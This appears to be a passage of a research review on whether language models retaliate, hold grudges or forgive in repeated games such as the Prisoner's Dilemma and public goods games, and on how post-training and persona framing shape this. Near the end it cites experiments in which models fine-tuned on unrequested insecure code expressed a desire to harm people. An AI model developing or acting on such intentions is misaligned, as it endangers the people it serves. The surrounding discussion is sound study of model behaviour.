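The best-known unforgiving model is GPT-4. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play two-player games against each other, against simple strategies and against people. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in the paper's 2023 preprint, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that had defected once. When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 was cooperating again by the third round.

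Without that sentence, GPT-4 behaved like a grim player. Refusing to forgive may have been profitable, since defecting against a player that keeps cooperating earns the highest payoff. But a player seeking the highest payoff would have kept defecting whether or not the other player could make mistakes. GPT-4's change of behaviour fits caution better, because an accidental defection is a weaker sign that the other player will defect again. It also fits blame, since people resent accidents less than deliberate harm. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that forgiveness was the right answer.

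Other models of that period forgave more. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at random, at varying rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were generally forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. A player cannot influence a random opponent, so defecting every time is the most profitable strategy. These models therefore lost points by forgiving, which makes their forgiveness hard to explain as payoff-seeking. However, they may not have detected that their opponents were random, and may have forgiven them to encourage cooperation.

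Some newer small models occasionally appear to play the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Leon and colleagues had four open models play 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini, with a different persona in the prompt for each game. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated in nearly every round. Gemma 3 12B was less predictable. At the lower of two temperature settings, the grim strategy was among the best descriptions of its play. But in a game of only 15 rounds, a player that stops cooperating for any reason soon after a defection will look like it is playing grim.

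### The memory curse

Most of these games are short, but in *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models, each playing against one or two copies of itself. They prompted the models to maximise their long-term rewards and to reason in writing before choosing, and told them that the game would very probably continue after each round.

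The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a Trust Game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players do well if both make high claims, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more of the past, which is the memory curse. In the other ten, by the researchers' count, cooperation stayed at 95% or more once the models could see at least two rounds.

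The table gives cooperation rates for three of the games when the models could see 2 past rounds and when they could see 80.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% |
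| gpt-oss-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% |

The falls in cooperation are often large, but each figure comes from only three runs, and those runs sometimes differed widely. Cooperation can also fall without a very long memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, gpt-oss-20B cooperated 85% of the time when it could see three past rounds and 36% when it could see five.

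Five of the seven models cooperated only 3% to 54% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could see no past rounds, but practically every time when they could see even one. This doesn't show that they are forgiving, because each was playing a copy of itself that also cooperated, so there was almost nothing to forgive. To find out whether these models hold grudges, researchers would have to make the copy defect now and then.

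Liu and colleagues explain the curse as a feedback loop. One player defects, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates. A short record soon drops both moves, but a long one keeps them visible for dozens of rounds. While visible, they make further defections more likely, and those enter the record too. This is similar to the earlier example of the trader and the proud villager, where one refusal made the next more likely.

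The researchers edited the record in the Trust Game to check whether its length or its content had reduced cooperation. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone can't be the cause. But the invented rounds removed the model's own defections as well as the other player's. A model with a grudge, a cautious model and a model that copies the record should all cooperate more after such an edit. Changing only the other player's moves would be a more informative test.

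Simple copying can't be the whole explanation, though. A player that defected in exact proportion to the defections on record would cooperate about as often on average with 80 rounds visible as with two. For cooperation to fall, the models must weigh defections more heavily than cooperative moves, or keep adding defections of their own.

The models' written reasoning shows few signs of growing anger. Words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with long records as with short ones, while words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, by 57% in gpt-oss-20B. In the combinations that avoided the curse, the reasoning referred to the long term more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that the affected models stop considering future cooperation rather than become more suspicious. Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, but these suggest that the curse reflects pessimism more than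 vengeance.

Another experiment mixed players with different memory lengths. In the Trust Game, a copy of Llama 4 Scout with an 80-round memory cooperated 28 percentage points less than a partner with a two-round memory. In a public goods game with two long-memory copies of gpt-oss-20B and one short-memory copy, the gap was 33 points. Liu and colleagues call the long-memory players "grudge-holders". The name fits insofar as these players were reacting to events no longer in their partners' memory, but caution could produce the same behaviour.

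Reasoning often lowered cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered without writing out its reasoning, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. That comparison comes from the game in which reasoning lowered the model's cooperation most. In the equivalent games for Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 3, cooperation fell by 77 and 65 percentage points. If these models had simply absorbed an impulse to retaliate, it should have appeared without reasoning too. But a model that answers immediately may just choose the friendly option without paying much attention to the earlier rounds.

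The researchers then trained Mistral 7B further on written reasoning about the public goods game, choosing examples that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model both to look ahead and to cooperate, as Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge. The trained model also played only copies of itself, so we can't tell whether it would forgive a player who kept defecting.

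Liu and colleagues note that in a 2021 experiment, people also cooperated less when their memory of past rounds was too long. Models could have picked up this tendency from human text, but any player that reacts more strongly to defection than to cooperation will do worse with a longer record, wherever that reaction comes from.

### Apologies and compensation

People often end a feud by apologising and making amends. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied this in newer models from four companies: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then made one more move. The payoffs were penalty points, and a player who defected against a cooperator got none while the cooperator got 10.

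In one version, a player who apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. The table shows what happened in that version after one player exploited the other. The first column covers all 60 such cases for each model. The other columns cover the 30 cases in which the researchers recorded the exploiter's compensation.

| Model | Exploited player defected next | Exploiter paid compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
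|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The first column is close to G(1), the defection rate one round after a defection. GPT-5.5 almost always forgave at once, while Mistral almost always retaliated. A tit-for-tat player would also retaliate every time here and might forgive in the next round, so even Mistral's 98% isn't evidence of a grudge. The experiment had no later rounds in which to test for one.

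Gemini's results suggest that compensation can matter. The exploited copy cooperated in all 8 cases where the other copy paid, but in only 4 of the 22 where the other copy only apologised. Gemini's payments averaged 5 points, and a payment of exactly 5 leaves both copies with 5 penalty points. So the exploited copy may have been responding to the restored equality, much as a responder who dislikes being behind accepts an even split.

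However, the models chose when to pay, so these are only associations. The 30 cases combine three sets of penalties, and Gemini may have paid more often under a set that also encouraged cooperation. The association was reversed for Claude, whose two copies both cooperated after 9 of 16 apologies without payment but after only 3 of 14 with payment.

Some of the defections that look vengeful may also have been attempts to cooperate by models that had confused the labels. The prompts called the moves Option A and Option B, and Claude sometimes described Option A, which was defection, as the cooperative choice. Mistral made a similar mistake. In all 30 cases in which the focal copy of Mistral had been exploited, it apologised, recommended that both players choose Option A for the sake of future cooperation, and then chose Option A itself.

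### A betrayal in a market game

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed one betrayal over several rounds. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro played firms deciding how much to produce. The more they produced in total, the lower the price. With quantities *x* and *y*, the first firm earned

x(15 − x − y)

If each firm maximized its own profit given the other's output, both would produce 5 units and earn 25. If they cooperated and produced 3.75 each, both would earn about 28.1. The two copies started at 5 and gradually cut production to 3.75 by the fifth round.

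The researchers then set one firm's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable way for it to betray the other firm. The other firm raised its own quantity to 5. When the researchers cut the first firm's quantity to 2.5, the other firm returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, though the firms exchanged no words.

They describe the increase to 5 units as punishment, but it cost the firm very little profit. When the other firm produces 5.625 units, the most profitable reply is about 4.69 units, which earns 21.97, while 5 units earns 21.88. By choosing 5, the firm gave up about 0.1 and reduced the other firm's profit by about 1.8. Both firms had also started at 5 units, so the model may simply have returned to the safe quantity once cooperation broke down.

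It gave up more profit by forgiving, at least in the short run. Against a firm producing 2.5 units, it earned 32.8 by producing 3.75 units, when it could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25. Giving up that profit to restore cooperation is sensible when more rounds are coming, and it is the opposite of what a grim player would do.

The model also stopped cooperating near the end of the game. In the final round of another run, it chose the most profitable quantity. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical description, the agents also stop punishing in the last round, when punishment has no further use. If that description is right, the model punishes to influence the other player, because a vengeful player would have no reason to stop then.

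They report only one such betrayal in detail, and the model may have been following instructions. In a similar game about bidding for a shared resource, they prompted the model to match low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round. If they gave it similar instructions in the production game, the prompt would explain both the retaliation and the forgiveness.

### Punishment in groups

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found almost no retaliation when Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing benefited the group but left the contributor with less. In some games, players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

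People who are punished sometimes retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. Teo looked for this in models by correlating the punishment a model received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every model size.

Punishment also didn't raise the Qwen models' contributions. In the final round, people contribute about 12 tokens more when they can punish than when they can't, while the Qwen models contributed between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens less. Part of this difference arises because people's contributions usually decline over the ten rounds when nobody can punish, and punishment prevents the decline. The models' contributions generally held steady or rose even without punishment, so there was less decline to prevent.

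The models often punished the wrong players. The versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low contributors, though this varied with the wording of the prompt. The 1.5 and 14 billion versions already did this in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so revenge can't explain it. Only the largest model tended to punish low contributors.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against retaliation than they seem. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what each player contributed in the current round, but not the punishment that the model received earlier. Without this information, a model can't retaliate. The program that read the models' answers also counted any answer it couldn't interpret as zero punishment. Teo expects this to have little effect on the correlation, but random zeros would tend to weaken it.

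In another test, Teo told the models how much each of the other players would contribute and asked for their own contribution. For every extra token from the others, the largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The smaller models responded much less. At least the largest model therefore gives less when told that others are giving less.

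## Does post-training strengthen or weaken these tendencies?

Post-training can do either, depending on what developers reward. Preference optimisation usually raises a model's expected reward while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as. For any given prompt, the best balance between the two is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

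Suppose a base model rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 half the time, and accepting earns 2 more units of reward than rejecting, perhaps because raters find it more gracious. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the rejection rate falls to 1/(1 + 7.4), or 12%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, or 55, and the rejection rate falls to 2%. If raters instead admired people who stand up for themselves, and rejecting earned the 2 extra units, the rejection rate would rise to 88% with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.5.

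The final rejection rate also depends on the base model's rate. With β = 1, a base model that rejected the offer 95% of the time would still reject it 72% of the time after training with the first of these rewards.

Post-training can reduce rejections even if nobody rewards acceptance. In the earlier example of the family feud, the model gave the proud villager a weight of 0.8 and the trader 0.2, and refused 73% of the time. If raters care only about tone and give the trader's businesslike manner 2 more units of reward, then with β = 1 the villager's weight falls to 0.35 and refusals fall to 35%. Developers probably include few Ultimatum Games in their preference data, so an indirect effect like this may matter more than any direct reward for accepting.

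### Copying answers and comparing them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining and doesn't anchor the model to its earlier behavior. If 70% of the examples accept a low offer, then with enough training the model should accept about 70% of the time, whatever its rate was before.

Preference optimisation can turn a 70% majority among raters into near-certainty in the model. If raters prefer accepting an offer to rejecting it 70% of the time, the usual model of their choices gives acceptance a reward that is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher. A language model that starts at 50% acceptance then ends at 70% if β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1. It ends at 84% if β is 0.5 and at more than 99.9% if β is 0.1.

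Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared post-training methods on survey opinions rather than games. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. Every model first had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some then had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one, and some had group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from the model and reinforces those that score better than the others.

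On questions like those in the training data, every combination of methods made the models' answers more one-sided than the data. Even SFT alone did this, contrary to the idealised calculation above. Combinations that ended with GRPO exaggerated the majority view least. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

The researchers then made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with answers ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and tried to undo their opinions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to the middle, but DPO on a balanced mixture left each one close to where it had started. The formula predicts the DPO result because when both answers earn the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same number and their ratio doesn't change. A model that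 already refuses low offers after SFT could therefore keep refusing them after preference training that has nothing to do with bargaining.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased the share of the gains from trade that Qwen models won in bargaining, and that reinforcement learning then returned them to roughly their original shares. The models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, bought and sold goods against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. SFT raised their share by 15 to 40 percentage points. For example, the 8-billion-parameter seller's share against o3-mini went from 25% to 65%. These figures measure only how tough the models were as bargainers, and a tougher bargainer is not necessarily a fairer one.

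### Seven model families before and after post-training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how post-training affects cooperation in seven open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the base version of each model with a version that had SFT and a third that had further training. The further training was DPO in four models, reinforcement learning from human feedback in two, and GRPO on maths problems in DeepSeekMath.

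The researchers tested whether post-training makes the memory curse worse by having each version play copies of itself for 200 rounds in seven games, with 84 sets of payoffs. They told the models to maximise their long-run points and said there was a 99% chance of another round. The models could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

On average, post-training made cooperation fall more when models saw a longer history. In the six games with two options, seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 after further training. The table lists the change for each family.

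| Family | Base | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B (from Qwen3) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (from Llama 3.1) | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr 7B (from Mistral) | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

SFT accounts for 6.9 of the 9.8 points of added decline. The remaining 2.8 points could be due to chance, since the confidence interval includes zero. InternLM2 is the exception, because its base model lost the most cooperation.

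The post-trained versions also cooperated less overall when they could see 40 rounds. In one game, each of three players could accept a loss to benefit the other two. The base models did so 54% of the time, compared with 14% after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after further training. In the Traveler's Dilemma, however, the post-trained versions made higher, more cooperative claims.

Further training made models more generous in some single decisions. In a one-round public goods game, the third versions contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the SFT versions. This mildly supports Araujo and Uhlig's suggestion that preference training produces altruistic offers. But over 200 rounds with a long record, the difference disappeared.

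### Are the base models playing the game?

A base model that doesn't respond to a game's payoffs won't respond to its earlier rounds either. In the public goods game, a contributor got back between 40% and 80% of each contribution, depending on the payoffs. The base versions of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 contributed at least 98% of the time whatever the return. The base version of Mistral contributed about 48% of the time, about as often as if it chose at random.

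SmolLM2's base version cooperated at least 99% of the time in five of the games, yet made almost the lowest possible claims in the Traveler's Dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative choice. A habit of picking a particular label or position on the list, whatever the option meant, could produce both results, but a general tendency to cooperate would not.

Liu, Du and colleagues report how each model family responded to payoffs in six games. Five of the seven base models showed little overall response in any of them, but the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 responded in some. For instance, as the cost of volunteering for a shared task rose from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the benefit, base OLMo 3's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30%.

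The contrast between base and post-trained models doesn't shrink in these two families, as it should if the small effect of history in base models were only noise. Averaging their rows in the table gives declines of about 2 points for the base models, 12 after SFT and 14 after further training. Two families are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the finding isn't just a result of base models failing to follow instructions.

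The format may still have put the base models at a disadvantage, because they had to write a rationale and then choose a label, which only the post-trained models had practised. The post-trained models' apparently stronger reaction to history may therefore partly reflect a better grasp of the task. Post-training also doesn't always produce this reaction. In the original memory-curse study, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in three of the games, even with 80 rounds of history in view.

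### Withdrawing cooperation and taking revenge

None of these games lets a player pay to punish another. A player who stops contributing to the public good, like one who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, may be angry, cautious or greedy.

The post-trained versions also responded more to changes in the return on contributing. As the return fell from 80% to 40%, contributions fell from 60% to 57% in the base models, from 43% to 34% after SFT, and from 42% to 31% after further training. This pattern fits models that are more sensitive to the cost of cooperating. People's anger can also depend on how much it costs them to act on it, but the pattern gives no sign that post-training adds anger.

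Revenge would be easier to recognise in the Assurance game, where each of three players either joins a project or takes a sure 3 points. In one version, joining earns 3.6 points if all three join and nothing otherwise. A player who stays out when the other two join can therefore punish them by 3.6 points each while giving up only 0.6. With a longer record, the SFT versions lost less cooperation on average than the base models did. The versions with further training lost more. But even these losses could reflect either revenge or fear, because a player who fears that someone else will stay out should also stay out.

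Liu, Du and colleagues also gave the models invented records and asked for a single decision. One record showed nobody cooperating for 20 rounds and then everybody cooperating. A model that still refused to cooperate after seeing this might be holding a grudge. But the averages they report combine this record with six other patterns and with prompts with no history, so we can't tell how the models responded to the return to cooperation.

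### When no more rounds are coming

In a separate test, the researchers examined whether earlier play still affects a model's behavior when no future rounds remain. They showed records from earlier public goods games to some copies of a model but not to others. They told some copies that the current round was the last, and others that another round would follow with 99% probability. They ran this test on the SFT and further-trained versions but not on the base models.

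| What the prompt said | Version | Contributed with the record visible | Effect of showing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | SFT | 36% | −16 points |
| Last round | Further training | 35% | −12 points |
| More rounds likely | SFT | 42% | −16 points |
| More rounds likely | Further training | 41% | −22 points |

Past records lowered mean contributions even in the last round, when withholding could no longer change anyone's later behavior. But the effect varied widely between model families. For the post-trained versions in that round, the average drop was 12 points with a standard deviation of 32, so the records must have raised contributions in some families.

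Withholding in the last round is also the payoff-maximising choice. With three players and contributions multiplied by 1.4, each token contributed returns 1.4/3, or 0.47 tokens, to the player who gave it. A pure payoff-maximiser would contribute nothing with or without a record, so the models weren't behaving like one. The record may have provoked retaliation, but it also lists what everybody earned, which may have reminded the models that withholding earns more, or they may have copied the withholding they saw. A better test would make withholding lower a player's own payoff in the last round, as in the altered final round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section.

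### Later stages of training

NVIDIA released versions of Nemotron-Cascade from several later stages of its training, so researchers can see what each stage adds in one model family. The table gives average cooperation in five of the games.

| Latest stage of training | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54% | 46% | −8 |
| SFT | 55% | 45% | −10 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 58% | 39% | −20 |
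| Instruction following | 64% | 53% | −11 |
| Maths | 65% | 54% | −11 |
| Programming | 61% | 53% | −7 |
| Software engineering | 62% | 52% | −10 |

Training on human preferences raised cooperation slightly when the model saw 2 rounds and lowered it when it saw 40. The next stage, which rewarded the model for following explicit instructions, raised cooperation in both conditions. Maths training then changed cooperation very little.

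DeepSeekMath's contributions to the public good with 40 rounds visible fell from about 99% in the base model to 36% after SFT and 4% after reinforcement learning on maths. In Zephyr, preference optimisation raised contributions in the same game from 54% to 89%, but it lowered cooperation from 27% to 15% in the game where players pay to benefit the other two. It is therefore hard to predict a method's effect on cooperation from its name, because the effect also depends on the answers that developers reward and the model they start from.

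### Reasoning models and costly punishment

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares how models with and without reasoning treat other players in games, using five pairs of models. Li and Shirado ran every game 100 times per model and did not say whether the players would meet again.

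Three of the games involved punishment. In the Ultimatum Game, the model stated its minimum acceptable share. In the second game, the model gave its partner 50 points, and the partner received double that amount but gave nothing back. The model could then pay to take 30 points from the partner. In the third, the model watched one player take points from another and could pay to take 30 points from the offender. The table shows the results first without reasoning and then with it, and also includes contributions in a public goods game.

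| Models | Contributed to public good | Minimum acceptable share | Punished own partner | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 10% → 7% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 9% → 8% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 10% → 22% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 20% → 22% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
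| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64% → 0% | 28% → 21% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Reasoning reduced giving in all five model pairs and made every model less likely to punish a partner who had given it nothing. Results were mixed in the other two punishment games, where R1 and Claude demanded more as responders and were slightly more likely to punish players who had wronged strangers. Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models consistently enforce norms less, but their results support this only for the game in which the model was the victim.

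GPT-4o hardly ever punished a partner who had failed to return its generosity, but nearly always punished someone who had taken points from a stranger. This fits the idea that post-trained models are stricter about unfairness to others than to themselves. However, the severity of the offences could also explain the difference, since failing to give is milder than taking.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. For Claude and Qwen, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so only the written reasoning changed. Prompting alone also had a large effect. GPT-4o contributed to the public good in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when prompted to write 15 reasoning steps first. Reasoning models may give less mostly because training makes them routinely think through the payoffs before answering.

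Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated at first but contributed less as the rounds went on, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. This could be retaliation, or GPT-4o may have learned to avoid being exploited.

### Rewarding and punishing

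Models punish less often when they can also reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The researchers compared the results with those of people in a similar experiment from 2006.

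| Player | Mean contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The five reasoning models at the bottom contributed less than the other four. They also relied more on punishment, averaging 0.50 punishments per reward, against 0.15 for the other four. All the models used fewer punishments per reward than people did. Punishments made up about 62% of people's sanctions, 47% of o3-mini's at high effort, and none of GPT-4o's.

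These are ratios, so a model with a high one may have punished only a few times. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from single runs. Still, o3-mini contributed more and leaned more towards punishment as its reasoning effort increased, which is evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish and unwilling to punish.

The models' preference for rewards may be sensible. A reward moves a token from one player to another, so the group loses nothing, while a punishment costs the group 4 tokens. The group can recover that loss only if the punishment persuades people to contribute more.

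Small open models punish freely when punishment is the only sanction available. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, at least one player paid to punish in 97% of the median model's runs, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment, so their punishment seems to have done little to enforce cooperation.

Newer reasoning models may depend more on how their partner behaves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. After accounting for other factors, the partner's strategy explained 84% of the remaining variation in the reasoning models' cooperation, and it tended to affect them more than it affected models without reasoning. Emotion, another factor in the experiment, had no significant effect. In a game where cooperating is best for everybody,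 the reasoning models always cooperated, while the others sometimes did not. This looks more like careful reciprocity than like o1's near-automatic defection.

Careful reciprocity includes retaliation but doesn't require a wish for revenge. The final round should help separate reciprocity from revenge, since retaliation can no longer influence the partner. The reasoning models differed from one another in that round.

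### Worse at predicting people, yet less cooperative

*COOPSHIFT* seems to be evidence against the idea that post-training weakens retaliation, since the post-trained models withdrew more cooperation when they saw more of the past. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people's moves in long games less well than base models do, and Binz and colleagues found a similar loss across many experiments. These two results could be read as evidence that post-training does weaken retaliation.

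The findings are compatible because predicting who will retaliate is different from retaliating often. A model that gave every betrayed player a 90% chance of defecting could not predict which of them would forgive, but it would defect 90% of the time if it played in their place.

Post-training may replace a model's varied picture of how people react with a more uniform policy. Wu and colleagues' observers punished nearly every unequal split at about the same rate, which fits this pattern. Whether the uniform policy is forgiving or strict would depend on the training and the game.

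The two kinds of study also gave the models different tasks. Shapira and colleagues had them continue a record of a person's game, while Liu, Du and colleagues told them to maximise long-run points against copies of themselves. A model could be poor at imitating an offended person and still infer from 40 rounds of defections that cooperating won't earn it more points. Researchers could connect the results by measuring how well each of the 21 versions in *COOPSHIFT* predicts people's moves after a betrayal, then letting the same versions play on from that point.

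## Do the tendencies belong to the model or to the character it is playing?

In every experiment so far, the model answered as some character, even if only the polite assistant its developer had trained it to play. A different prompt can remove a refusal or a grudge that belongs to that character, but one that belongs to the model should appear whichever character the model plays.

### Role-play

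*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that such behaviour belongs to the character. It describes a chatbot as starting from a hidden prompt that announces a dialogue, describes one speaker as, say, a helpful assistant, and gives some sample exchanges. The model then writes what such a speaker would plausibly say next. Because the description is short, the user's words and the model's own replies extend or overwrite it as the conversation grows. A user can therefore lead the model into a role its developer never intended, sometimes without meaning to.

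This account draws on a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Janus, who called language models simulators. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* retells one of the essay's examples. A user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a very intelligent AI would answer it and got a good one. The model had the same knowledge both times, but the second prompt called for a cleverer speaker. Similarly, a model that accepts an offer of $1 out of $10 may only have written a plausible reply for the speaker in the prompt, and a small change to the prompt could produce a speaker who refuses.

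Shanahan and colleagues think a model settles its part as it goes along, whereas an actor usually knows his before the play begins. They compare this to the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model playing this game gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the user gives up and has the model reveal the object several times from the same point, it sometimes names different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers.

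Researchers could test for a grudge in a similar way. Suppose a model keeps defecting long after the other player has resumed cooperating. Researchers could return to the same round many times and ask the model each time why it is defecting. If it writes about revenge in some runs, caution in others and points in the rest, it probably had no settled motive when it defected. Because its explanations may be unreliable, researchers could also use the altered final round described earlier, in which defecting loses points and protects nobody. A model with a settled grudge should defect there in nearly every run.

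If the role-play account is right, retaliation should depend heavily on the text so far. A prompt that reads like a family feud should produce more of it than one that reads like a trading log. A grudge should also end with the conversation, unless the next one includes a record of it. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying model has no goals of its own, so it can't be vengeful, although it can play someone who is. But they write mainly about base models, and they say it is unclear how well the account fits a model after reinforcement learning.

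### A character selected in post-training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to post-trained chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, whose human-like traits need no special training. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes human-like behaviour as the default. If so, the Assistant could tend to resent bad treatment even though no developer ever rewarded that tendency.

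On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model gives a weight of 90% to a patient Assistant and 10% to a vindictive one. It is then trained on an example in which the Assistant insults a user who was rude to it. A patient character would do this 5% of the time and a vindictive one 60% of the time, so the example multiplies the odds of the vindictive character by 12, from 1:9 to 12:9, which raises its weight from 10% to 57%. The model might then also retaliate in a bargaining game, although this training didn't involve bargaining.

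The request before the answer also matters. If the user in the training example had asked the Assistant to play an offended shopkeeper, both characters might comply 90% of the time. The odds would stay at 1:9, so the example would provide no evidence about the Assistant's temper.

Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests went on to express a desire to harm people. Models did not change in this broader way when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was nearly the same in both cases, but only the unrequested code suggested a malicious author. Researchers could run a similar experiment on retaliation by training one copy of a model on revenge that the user requested and another on revenge that the user did not request. They could then compare how often the two copies reject low offers.

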